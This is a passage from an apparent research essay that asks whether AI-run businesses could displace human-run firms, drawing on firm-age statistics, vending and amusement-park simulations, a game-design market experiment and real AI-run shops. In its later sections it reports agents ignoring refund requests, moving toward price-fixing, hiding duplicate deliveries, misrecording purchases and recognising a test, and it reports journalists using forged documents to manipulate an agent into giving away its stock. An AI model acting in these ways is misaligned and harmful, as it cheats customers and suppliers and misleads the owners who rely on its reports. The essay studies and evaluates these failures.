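But this treats all firms as equally likely to close, and most closures are among young and small ones. In *Factory Closures Are Concentrated Among Small and Young Establishments*, Poleg found that young workplaces in American manufacturing closed about 3.9 times as often in 2025 as those at least ten years old. Once every new firm was AI-run, most of the firms that closed young would be AI-run too, so replacing them would not raise the AI-run share, and most of the old human-run firms would remain.

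The ages of today's workplaces give a better estimate. If every new workplace from now on were AI-run, and these workplaces opened, grew and closed as new ones have in the past, the AI-run share in ten years would equal the share now less than ten years old. The table applies this method to the March 2025 age figures in Grimoldby's *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* (2026), which also covers the country as a whole.

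| Years after all new workplaces become AI-run | AI-run share of US workplaces | AI-run share of US private-sector jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 3% |
| 20 | about 74% | about 43% |
| 32 | 86% | 62% |

AI-run workplaces would make up half of all workplaces in somewhat under ten years, since 57% of workplaces are now less than ten years old. They would take about 25 years to reach half of all jobs, because older workplaces tend to be larger. Workplaces that opened before March 1993 make up only 14% of workplaces but employ 38% of the workforce.

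Survivors grow, but too slowly to change this much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) follows the workplaces that opened around March 1994. Those still open had an average of 9.1 employees in 1995 and 22.7 in 2017. But so many had closed by 2017 that the group's total employment had fallen from 4.1 million jobs to 2.3 million.

Turnover also differs by industry. In March 2018, workplaces less than a year old had 4.7% of the jobs in hotels and restaurants but only 0.7% in manufacturing, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *43.9 percent of private employment in business establishments at least 25 years* (2019). If AI-run firms spread only as new entrants, they would become established in hotels and restaurants long before manufacturing.

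The estimate of 25 years assumes that AI-run newcomers behave like past newcomers. Cheaper management might let them grow faster or drive out more existing firms. Existing firms could also adopt AI themselves, which would make turnover much less important. The official figures would also leave out some AI-run firms, such as an online shop run by an agent alone, because the Bureau counts a workplace as open only if it has employees. Nearly 30 million American firms have no employees, about twice as many as in 1997.

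### Fewer new firms, with fewer customers

New workplaces have become less important to the American economy over the past few decades. Poleg finds in Census data that they make up a smaller share of all workplaces than in the late 1970s. According to the California Center for Jobs and the Economy, workplaces that had opened in the previous three months provided between 1.6% and 2% of private jobs throughout the 1990s, but only 1% in early 2016.

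The number of new workplaces has since recovered, but they are small. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics data, the number of new workplaces rose by 37% between the first quarters of 2016 and 2026, from 236,000 to 323,000, yet their share of jobs stayed at 0.7%. Their average size fell from 3.3 employees to 2.9. Cheap AI management might simply produce more firms this small.

New firms often stay small for reasons that better management would not fix quickly. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, in *The Slow Growth of New Plants* (2016), studied American factories that made simple products such as concrete and cardboard boxes. New plants were at least as efficient as old ones and charged slightly lower prices, but they sold much less. They took more than a decade to close most of that gap, as they built up a customer base. Low prices probably wouldn't win customers quickly for an AI-run wholesaler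 of bicycle parts either, since they didn't do so even for a product as uniform as concrete.

### Newcomers or incumbents

Two well-known studies seem to disagree about how much new firms matter. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) studied American shops between 1987 and 1997 and found that the opening and closing of shops accounted for nearly all the growth in retail labour productivity. New shops were much more productive than those that closed, while shops that stayed open improved very little. This looks like Schumpeter's creative destruction, and it would support the idea that AI-run newcomers replace human-run incumbents.

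In *How Destructive Is Innovation?* (2019), Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow concluded that most American productivity growth between 1983 and 2013 came from incumbents, chiefly from improvements to their own products. They could not observe the improvements directly, so they inferred them from changes in employment. A firm that takes over a rival's product should suddenly gain many jobs while the rival loses them, whereas one that improves its own product should change size only a little. They found too many small changes and too few large ones for creative destruction to be the main source of growth. The result depends on these assumptions about how innovation affects jobs, but the data covered almost all private businesses rather than one industry.

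The studies conflict less than they appear to. In retail, many of the productive "entrants" were new branches of national chains rather than new firms. Smith, Blackwood and colleagues (2024), in *Productivity Dispersion and Structural Change in Retail Trade*, followed the sector until 2017 and again found that new shops from existing firms were important. By the last ten years of their data, however, improvements at continuing shops had become the largest source of growth.

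Canadian job figures also suggest that most job gains and losses come from existing firms growing or shrinking. According to Statistics Canada (2026), gross job creation in Canada's private sector was 10.7% of employment in 2023, and existing firms contributed 9.4 percentage points. Gross job destruction was 7.6%, and closures contributed 1.1 points.

If AI management spreads as earlier improvements did, much of the spread will probably come from established companies opening AI-run branches or changing how they manage existing ones. The precedent is weakest for a new firm that has nothing but an AI manager.

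### Chain stores

Chain stores are the best-known case of standardised management displacing independent owners. A branch manager can follow set procedures, so she needs less skill than an independent shopkeeper, who has to choose stock, find suppliers and set prices herself.

The chains took a long time to win. Schumpeter was already describing the doomed small retailer in 1942, but *The Evolution of U.S. Retail Concentration* (Smith and Ocampo, 2022) reports that firms with a single shop still made most American retail sales in the early 1980s. By the end of the period it covers, large national firms dominated the sector. The paper also finds that sales became more concentrated within local markets as well as nationally between 1992 and 2012, so the chains were displacing local rivals and not merely spreading into new towns.

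But the best independents survived. Chain shops were more productive on average, yet almost 20% of single-shop firms were in the most productive fifth of all shops, close to the share expected if belonging to a chain made no difference. Weak shops lasted too. *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* (2025) reports that the gap between the bottom and the middle of the productivity range widened between 1987 and 2017. When shops were weighted by number of employees, the gap narrowed, because more and more people worked in chain stores that resembled each other. AI-run firms could likewise come to dominate the middle of a market while very good and very bad human-run firms survive.

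The comparison fails in an important way, because chains won with more than adequate management. They bought in bulk, ran better distribution networks, and had people at headquarters, some of them exceptionally able, who designed the procedures that ordinary branch managers followed. A merely competent AI supplies something like the branch manager, but not the headquarters or the bulk discount. A large company that already has both could use it to run more branches, while a founder with one warehouse would get only a cheaper manager.

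Chains also kept human managers in their branches. Retail employment in the United States more than doubled between 1958 and 2000 (Jarmin, Klimek and Miranda 2009, *The Role of Retail Chains*). Chains are therefore a much stronger precedent for standardising managers' work than for handing it to a machine.

### Index funds

Index funds are a closer example of how cheap, ordinary decisions can beat expensive, skilled ones. An index fund buys shares in every company in a market index, such as the 500 large American companies in the S&P 500, instead of paying a manager to pick the best. It is designed to return close to the market average, and its fees are very low.

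The economist William Sharpe explained in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991) why index funds beat most professional investors. All investors together own the whole market, so on average they earn the market return. Index investors earn that return before fees, so everyone else must also earn it on average before fees. Active managers charge more, so the average actively managed dollar earns less after fees. If the market returns 7% a year, an index fund charging 0.1% turns $10,000 into about $74,000 over 30 years, while an average active fund charging 1% turns it into about $57,000. A few managers may be gifted enough to justify their fees, but the average customer cannot easily identify them in advance.

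Even with this advantage, index funds spread slowly. When the American fund company Vanguard launched the first one for ordinary investors in 1976, it hoped to raise $150 million but raised about $11 million. Index funds did not overtake actively managed funds in the United States until around the end of 2023, according to the research company Morningstar. The shift took almost half a century, even though savers can move their money far more easily than a bike shop can change suppliers.

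Index funds worked because they guaranteed investors the average result of everyone else's decisions, and AI managers cannot offer that guarantee. The owner of a wholesaler who hires an average manager is not assured of the average wholesaler's profit. Her AI has to choose the stock and set the prices, and if it chooses badly, she can do much worse than average. An index fund also relies on other investors to study companies and set sensible share prices, whereas an AI-run wholesaler would have to find out for itself what its customers wanted.

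## Controlled experiments: simulated businesses and test markets

Records of past firms show that an AI would have to do little to match many human managers. Most of the careful evidence on whether one can comes from simulated businesses, where every manager starts with the same money, customers and suppliers, and researchers can run the same year several times to separate skill from luck.

### One vending machine

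The best-known simulation comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of small businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to keep. The agent searched the web for wholesalers, ordered stock by email, set prices and told a helper program when to fill the machine. Another AI wrote the wholesalers' replies. A formula calculated daily sales from the price, the weather and the day of the week. After 2,000 messages, the agent's score was its cash plus the value of its unsold stock.

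Each of these jobs is easy, but the agents had trouble doing them for months. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average, $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended at $476, less than it had started with. In its shortest run, the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so it had nothing to put in the machine. It decided to close the business, and when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Every model failed in some runs, and Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when a model's memory filled up.

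For comparison, one person who had never seen the task played for five hours and finished with $844. Two of the nine models beat that on average, but every model had at least one run that ended below it. One attempt by one person is very weak evidence about human managers, but the comparison illustrates why averages are not enough, since an owner with one vending machine gets only one run.

Andon Labs later made the task harder with *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts a simulated year and scores the agent only on the money in its account at the end. Some suppliers now quote absurd prices or change the terms after agreeing to them. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

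Current models rarely break down as the early ones did, and the best make steady profits. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives scores from late September 2026 and the cost of running some of the models for the year. The last column of the table subtracts that cost and the $500 starting balance from each score.

| Model | Final balance | Cost of running the model | Gain after both deductions |
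|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

These figures support the premise that AI management is cheap. A year of decisions cost between $104 and $810, not counting any time people spent checking on the agent. GPT-6 Astra remained slightly ahead of GPT-6 Sol even with its own cost subtracted, but the $381 difference is well within the margin of error.

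They are less helpful on whether the AI manages as well as an ordinary person, because Andon Labs gives an estimate instead of a human score. *Vending-Bench 2*, a short description of the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that, so someone who could earn $63,000 would be worth hiring over it at any salary up to about $48,000. But an ordinary vending operator might earn far less, and the argument about competent AI depends on how the AI compares with that operator.

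The best score has been rising by about $822 a month in a nearly straight line. At that rate, AI would need almost five more years to reach $63,000. Newer models do not always do better, though. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), published in November by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that Claude Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's newest model, ranked twelfth. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. It also identified the setting as a test and recalled text about the formula behind customers' purchases. When a supplier went bankrupt, it identified the event as a possible set-up. This was partly right, since the designers had planned for bankruptcies, but a model that treats its suppliers as possibly fake may act differently with real ones.

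In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can undercut each other. When GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 shared a location, GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, but all three agents had lower average balances than when they ran alone. The drop was 27% for GPT-6 Sol, 25% for Grok 4.7 and 12% for Opus 5.5. Competition cut profits, as it did among the bicycle-parts wholesalers, but substantial profits remained because no new competitor could install a fourth machine in response.

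### Twenty machines and a simple program

AI managers could also compete with conventional software. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five recent models with a conventional program that follows fixed rules. Each manager had 40,000 yuan, 180 simulated days and 20 vending machines at factories, campuses, offices, shops and housing estates, and chose from 1,372 products. Orders took about three days to reach a shared warehouse, stock went out of date, and each visit to refill a machine cost 35 yuan. Shi and colleagues based the simulated customers' tastes on six months of real sales at 99 machines.

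The program looked at the last 30 days of sales, worked out how much stock each site needed, refilled the machines weekly and tried small price changes to see which ones were profitable. It finished with about 211,000 yuan. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 and beat the program in all three of its runs. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, and none of their twelve runs beat the program.

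All fifteen AI runs made money, but the four weaker models also wasted it in ways a careful shopkeeper would notice. Kimi K3 ordered another 80 units of a product that had not sold for weeks, when 2,158 were already in the warehouse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid the visiting fee to add four items to one machine, a day after its previous visit. GLM-5.3-Flash asked for more stock than the warehouse held, corrected the request, and made the same mistake five days later. Claude Sonnet 5.5 threw away very little, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of the days.

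Experience also didn't help much. In 13 of the 15 runs, the business grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that changing conditions may be part of the reason, but an agent that repeats a mistake after correcting it is not learning the way a new shop manager would.

The study ran each model only three times, in one simulated world, and most of the models were smaller and cheaper than their developers' best. GPT-6.1 Sol's success is therefore at least as informative as the failures. By the study's figures, the model cost roughly $240 to run for the half-year, which is trivial compared with the extra 98,000 yuan it made.

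The program's second place complicates the economic argument. Rules for reordering stock are decades old and cost almost nothing to run, and a human owner can use them while making every other decision herself. A weak AI manager would have to compete with a human who already has a computer doing her most tedious work well. A strong AI could use the same rules, so the human's advantage may not last.

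### An amusement park and expert players

Mini Amusement Parks, a simulation from the company Skyfall AI, produced the widest gap between people and AI. In *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)*, Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) had AI models build rides and shops on a small grid, hire cleaners and mechanics, set prices and order stock. The easy game lasted 50 days. The medium game lasted 100 and added research, which players had to pay for before building better attractions. The score was the park's final value.

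OpenAI's GPT-5 did best of the AI models. In the easy game it averaged 8.8% of what expert human players achieved. In the medium game its score fell to 4.4%, or 6.5% after 100 days of practice. The experts built more valuable parks in the longer game because they had more time to profit from early investments, while most of the AI models fell further behind. Some models researched expensive roller coasters that they could never afford to build. Claude and Gemini did nothing on more than 40% of turns.

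The comparison was deliberately unequal. The human players could retry a park as often as they liked and share their strategies online, while the AI normally got the manual and a record of its last five turns. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues describe the human scores as a ceiling, which is useful for measuring how far AI is from the best players. These scores are the wrong comparison for a merely competent AI manager, which only has to match a first-time player who has read the manual and might also have built a poor park.

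GPT-5 is also old. OpenAI's best score on Vending-Bench 2 doubled between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both newer than GPT-5. The amusement park results are good evidence that AI was bad at long-term investment in late 2025, but weak evidence about AI now.

### A market with real buyers

Simulated customers buy according to a formula, but to sell to real ones, an AI has to work out what people like. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in a small market for computer games, with 1,025 people in the United States and real payments.

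In the first of three studies, 296 participants designed games and then bought each other's. Each designer started with a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and improved it by sending three messages to an AI coding agent. Designers could play the new version after each change. For the AI-only games, the researchers asked a second AI to make the same plain game "much more creative, engaging, and fun to play". It sent one message to the same coding agent and did not test the result.

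Each buyer tried a game and named the most she would pay, up to $1, to play it for at least another minute instead of the plain version. A computer then drew a random price, and she bought the game only if the price was below her limit. Under this rule, naming a false limit could only hurt her. The designer received the amount the buyer named.

Buyers valued the AI's games at $0.47 on average and the participants' games at $0.37, a gap of 0.31 standard deviations. If the valuations followed a bell curve, the average AI game would be valued above about 62% of the participants' games.

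In the other two studies, 180 professionals from creative industries acted as designers and 549 new people acted as buyers. The professionals' games were worth 0.16 standard deviations less than the AI's, so by the same calculation the average AI game would beat about 56% of theirs. Buyers rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. But only 51 of the professionals worked in video games, and the others were graphic designers and online content creators. A team of experienced game designers might have done better.

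Conlon and Schwardmann found that the AI was also ahead among the most valued games, with no sign that the hundreds of people had produced a few brilliant ones it couldn't match. They suggest that the AI had more ideas. Its messages averaged 235 words, compared with 89 for the professionals and 60 for the amateurs.

Before they saw the AI's work, amateur designers predicted that its games would sell for 9 cents less than their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read its idea, before playing the game. Human founders may be just as overconfident about AI-run rivals. If so, they would keep opening and funding businesses for some time after they had become likely to lose.

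### Whether buyers prefer human work

Conlon and Schwardmann also told some buyers, chosen at random, whether a human or an AI had designed each game. If people wanted human-made products for their own sake, this should have reduced the AI's lead. The lead was 6.8 cents among buyers who were not told and 6.0 cents among those who were. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no detectable difference either. Buyers who were not told who had designed the games could not tell which were which. They gave AI games a 59% chance of being human work and human games a 58% chance.

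The evidence against a preference for human work is weaker than those figures suggest, because the estimates are imprecise. By a calculation from the reported statistics, the study can't rule out that disclosure cut the AI's lead by as much as 6 or 7 cents. But buyers who knew who had designed the games still paid clearly more for the AI's, so any such preference was too small to erase its lead.

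This supports the premise that customers choose by results, at least for a cheap product that people use alone. Cyclists buying a brake cable seldom know who set its price. They might care more about who answers when they call for advice, but the experiment didn't test anything like that.

Nobody in the study went out of business, despite its title. Buyers compared each game with a plain version and never had to choose between a human's game and the AI's, so the results do not translate into market shares. The designers paid no rent, and none of them could use one success to finance the next. Designing a game that someone plays for a minute is also a small part of running a games company, which has to finish products on time, pay its staff and get noticed. But the study does show that AI can be good at guessing what customers will enjoy, which many people had expected to remain a human strength.

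### Whether a person with AI beats AI alone

The human designers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment all had an AI to write their code, so it in effect compared AI working alone with AI directed by people. Human direction made the games worse. Watching the AI design a game before designing their own helped people a little. Buyers rated their games as more creative and polished but did not pay significantly more for them, and the games still sold for less than the AI's.

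The designers had to supply the ideas, however, and that may be the worst use of a person. An experienced manager who picked the best of ten AI proposals might do better than either the manager or the AI alone. None of the designers in the experiment worked this way.

An older trial in Kenya tested AI as an adviser to people running real firms. Otis and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), followed 640 small business owners for five months. They randomly assigned some to get an AI business mentor, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, through WhatsApp, and gave the rest a standard business guide. On average, the mentor had no effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses were doing well at the start gained about 15%, while those whose businesses were doing badly lost about 8%.

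Struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems than the other group did, and the advice on those problems was less useful. This weakens the hope, suggested by the surveys of management practices, that AI will help the worst-managed firms most. Even with an adviser, a weak owner still has to choose the questions, judge the answers and act on them.

The trial is weaker evidence about an AI that runs the firm itself, because Otis and colleagues had no group of firms under AI control and GPT-4 is far behind current models. An AI in charge would choose which problems to work on, so it would not depend on the owner's judgment in the same way, but nobody would filter out its bad ideas. The results do suggest that human owners who use AI would not all fare alike, since a good owner may remain hard to beat while a bad one may be better off letting the AI decide.

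### Three measures of general ability

Experiments with vending machines and small games cover little of what managers do. Broader tests of AI give some idea of how far the results might apply to the rest of a manager's work.

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as the professionals'. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. About a year later, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%. But Fable 5.2 came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, where GPT-6 Astra led, so an owner could not pick an AI manager for her firm by looking up which model is best in general.

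For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own research business and graded the results by hand. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the employee standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to tell which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

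Those are serious faults in a manager. An AI that settles for its first attempt might never test whether the wholesaler it runs should sell directly to cyclists, and an AI that overrates its own work is a poor choice to make final decisions. But Epoch AI employs skilled researchers, so an AI could fall short of their standard and still be as good as an ordinary manager at an ordinary firm.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), the evaluation group METR reports that public models now complete tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

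The 27-hour result is for tasks that the model completes only half the time, and a manager who failed that often would soon be out of work. If the model were equally likely to fail in each hour of a task, it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 24 minutes, which is long enough to check an invoice but not to plan a new warehouse. If the doubling continued at the same rate for another year, the 24 minutes would grow to about four hours. However, METR's tasks are mostly software problems, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with answers that a computer can check. Progress may be slower on investment decisions, which have no such answers.

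### What the simulations leave out

A simulated vending machine comes with customers, but a new firm has to find them. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300 and three days, and none earned any revenue. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 ventures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money.

Real managers also face people who try to cheat them. Vending-Bench 2 includes dishonest suppliers, but a successful AI-run firm would attract people who studied its particular weaknesses. If a thief found a message that persuaded one AI manager to send goods without payment, the same message would probably work on every copy of that manager.

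The simulations include few legal penalties. AutoVend fines agents for selling out-of-date food, but Vending-Bench does not punish them for lying to suppliers or ignoring customers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games. In one game, it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty. It recognised that fixing prices with its rivals might break American competition law, but later moved towards fixing them anyway. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that its suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate deliveries.

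An AI that did this in a real firm could lose its suppliers or face lawsuits, so some of the simulated profits are too high, though perhaps not by much. GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 in refunds and still beat Opus 5. Andon Labs also found that GPT-6 Astra, the highest scorer, never lied, and that Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing about thirty times but always rejected it.

AutoVend also has no staff to manage. Refilling a machine costs 35 yuan, and the worker who does it never calls in sick, steals the takings or argues. Real managers spend much of their day on such problems, and an AI's skill at ordering stock is no evidence that a warehouse team would follow its instructions.

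The results also come from few runs. Andon Labs averages five or six per model, and AutoVend three. If an AI manager had a 2% chance each year of ruining its firm, there would be an 89% chance of seeing no failure in six one-year runs. Researchers would need about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With GPT-6 Sol that would cost about $16,000, which an owner with many shops could reasonably ask for. Even then, the runs would reveal only the kinds of disaster built into the simulation.

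## Real businesses run by AI agents

Since 2025, a few companies have put AI agents in charge of real vending machines, shops and websites. Andon Labs, which made Vending-Bench, set up most of the businesses that have been publicly described, so they are closer to one long experiment than to a set of independent cases. The other main example is Skyfall AI, which built the amusement park simulation and has since bought three online businesses for its agents to run.

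| Business | What the AI decided | What people did | Degree of handover | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office machines, from 2025 | Stock, prices, orders, replies to customers | Refilled the machines and improved the agent | Full operation under human owners | Anthropic and Andon Labs |
| Newsroom machine, late 2025 | Stock, prices, orders | Refilled the machine | Full operation under human owners | Journalists who used it |
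| Andon Market, San Francisco, from April 2026 | Stock, prices, opening hours, hiring, rotas | Served customers, employed the staff, reviewed a dismissal | Between human approval and full operation | Andon Labs |
| Andon Café, Stockholm, from April 2026 | Stock, suppliers, hiring, permits | Made the food and coffee, fixed technical problems | Full operation under human owners, with some help | Andon Labs and visiting reporters |
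| Skyfall's three online businesses, from 2026 | Marketing, customer emails, website changes | Set the goals and approved the main decisions | Operation with human approval | Skyfall |

### Office vending machines

Project Vend began in 2025 at Anthropic's San Francisco office, where Andon Labs installed a small vending operation and put Anthropic's model Claude in charge of it under the name Claudius. The first phase lost money. Schäfer writes in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the model also went through an identity crisis. According to Anthropic's June 2025 account, Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to colleagues who asked for them, and told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer.

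For the second phase, in late 2025, Anthropic switched Claudius to newer versions of Claude and gave it a customer database, a better web browser and an AI boss called Seymour Cash. According to the software firm IntuitionLabs, results improved at every location and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Because the model, the tools and the boss all changed together, it's impossible to tell from the results alone which of them helped. Anthropic thought the boss had contributed little, and that it had helped more to make Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Ordinary routines like these also raised productivity in the Indian textile plants.

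*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, no longer thought people could run the office machine much better than the AI. He may be right, but nobody ran a similar machine under a human manager to check. The customers also worked for the company that made the AI. And a positive margin on snacks isn't necessarily a profit after space, computing and the person who refills the machine are paid for.

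Anthropic and Andon Labs also put a machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* and told its agent to order stock, set prices and make a profit. Customers there were less friendly, and Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes how quickly they manipulated the agent. The journalists used arguments and forged company documents, and the agent eventually gave away its entire stock. This bankrupted the machine, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

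The newsroom lost only hundreds of dollars, and its journalists tried much harder to break the agent than ordinary customers would. But an AI-run wholesaler would have goods worth stealing, so thieves might try just as hard.

A later agent resisted this kind of attack better. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 editors and reporters at *Fortune* tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that bought supplies for attendees. Lichtenberg reports that it refused to buy firearms and rejected a request backed by a forged letter on the hotel's letterhead. It did worse at ordinary purchasing. When dozens of requests arrived together, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. The night before the conference, it ordered everything in a rush, and the supplies barely arrived in time. Most managers have to handle many tasks at once, and Petersson acknowledged that the agent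 is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred.

### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Market is a gift shop that sells books, candles, prints and games. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and watches the shop through security cameras. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff.

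The shop has not made a profit. By late April, Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth, according to figures the founders gave Leib (2026) for *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. Andon Labs has since published the accounts on its website and on a screen in the shop. In September, Schäfer reported that after about four months Luna had sold 800 items for about $25,000 and had about $62,000 left. Computing alone had cost about $26,000, or about $32.50 per item sold, which is more than the average sale price of about $31.

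The remaining $62,000 makes the shop look healthier than it is. Leib puts the rent at about $7,500 a month, or $30,000 over four months. Even before wages, the rent, computing and first $15,000 of stock add up to at least $71,000, which is $46,000 more than the shop took in. Yet the balance had fallen by only $38,000, so somebody else is probably paying some of the bills. A shop assistant interviewed for Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* said the shop's backers would cover its rent and operations for three years, so Luna had no pressure to make a profit.

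A rough monthly account shows what the shop would lose if it had to pay for everything, assuming that goods cost half their selling price and that the two full-time workers earn $25 an hour.

| | Per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $6,250 | Reported |
| Cost of the goods sold | −$3,100 | Assumed |
| Rent | −$7,500 | Reported |
| Wages | −$8,700 | Assumed |
| Computing for the AI | −$6,500 | Reported |
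| Result | −$19,550 | |

Even if the AI were free, the shop would lose about $13,000 a month, because its sales don't cover the rent. To break even, it would need to sell about five times as much with a free manager and about seven times as much with Luna.

The computing bill still counts against the premise that AI management is cheap. At this rate, Luna costs $78,000 a year, nearly four times as much as the AI manager in the wholesaler example and probably no less than a human shop manager. Newer models may do the same work for much less, since GPT-6 Sol ran a simulated vending machine for a year for $104, but that job didn't include watching cameras, answering a telephone or supervising staff.

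Some of Luna's mistakes would drive away customers. It priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48, though the label underneath gave the normal price as $25. It originally planned to have no price tags, so that customers would have to phone it for prices, but the staff overruled it and labelled the goods. Customers still had to pay through Luna, even with an assistant at the counter. When a reporter from the news site SFGate tried to buy an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

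Backlund, Andon Labs' other founder, told Leib that Luna could do each of a shopkeeper's tasks but might lack a strategic element. This fits the accounts. Choosing stock, setting prices and hiring assistants are useless if the shop sells nothing that local people want.

### A worker who was late 17 times

In August 2026, Luna became known for dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan's account suggests that the AI was too lenient, although the headlines made it sound ruthless. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action. Eventually, people at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson thought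 a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

This weakens the hope, raised by the Indian textile trial, that AI managers would keep good routines going. Luna stopped applying its own rule even though it had not resigned or run out of time. A simple program that counted late arrivals and sent a reminder after the third would probably have prevented this, so the fault may be easy to fix once somebody notices which routines the AI has forgotten.

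The dismissal also bears on how much of the management Andon Labs had handed over. Andon Market's website called Luna the shop's owner and credited it with every hire and every product. But Andon Labs signed the lease and formally employs the staff, so Luna owns nothing in the ordinary sense. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, says more modestly that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and consults a "Board" when its tools fail or it is unsure about strategy. Luna told Sherwood News that the board consists of advisers at Andon Labs who help with certain things.

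SFGate's reporter thought people still had to approve every decision, which is hard to reconcile with Luna's account. Supervision probably varied. Nobody seems to have checked the price of the atomic bomb book, but Andon Labs treated a dismissal as too serious to leave to Luna.

The staff also do some of the managing. One assistant told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored instructions to check something in the back room because that would have left the shop floor unattended. Luna also mistook an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and kept asking him to pick it up. Even so, he called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

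### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026, managed by an AI agent called Mona. Mona handled much of the setup well. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that it arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs on LinkedIn, opened accounts with wholesalers and got a permit for outdoor seating. The café later passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, according to Lichtenberg.

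Mona's purchasing was much worse. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' own list of orders, which included 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling, so it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

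Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that Mona made these ordering mistakes because the model could take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of an old order no longer fitted, Mona had no information that the order had been placed. This would explain why it bought napkins twice, but not why it bought eggs for a café that cannot cook them. Memory limits did not clearly explain the failures in Vending-Bench either. A longer memory might therefore help Mona less than an ordinary stock list and a description of the kitchen.

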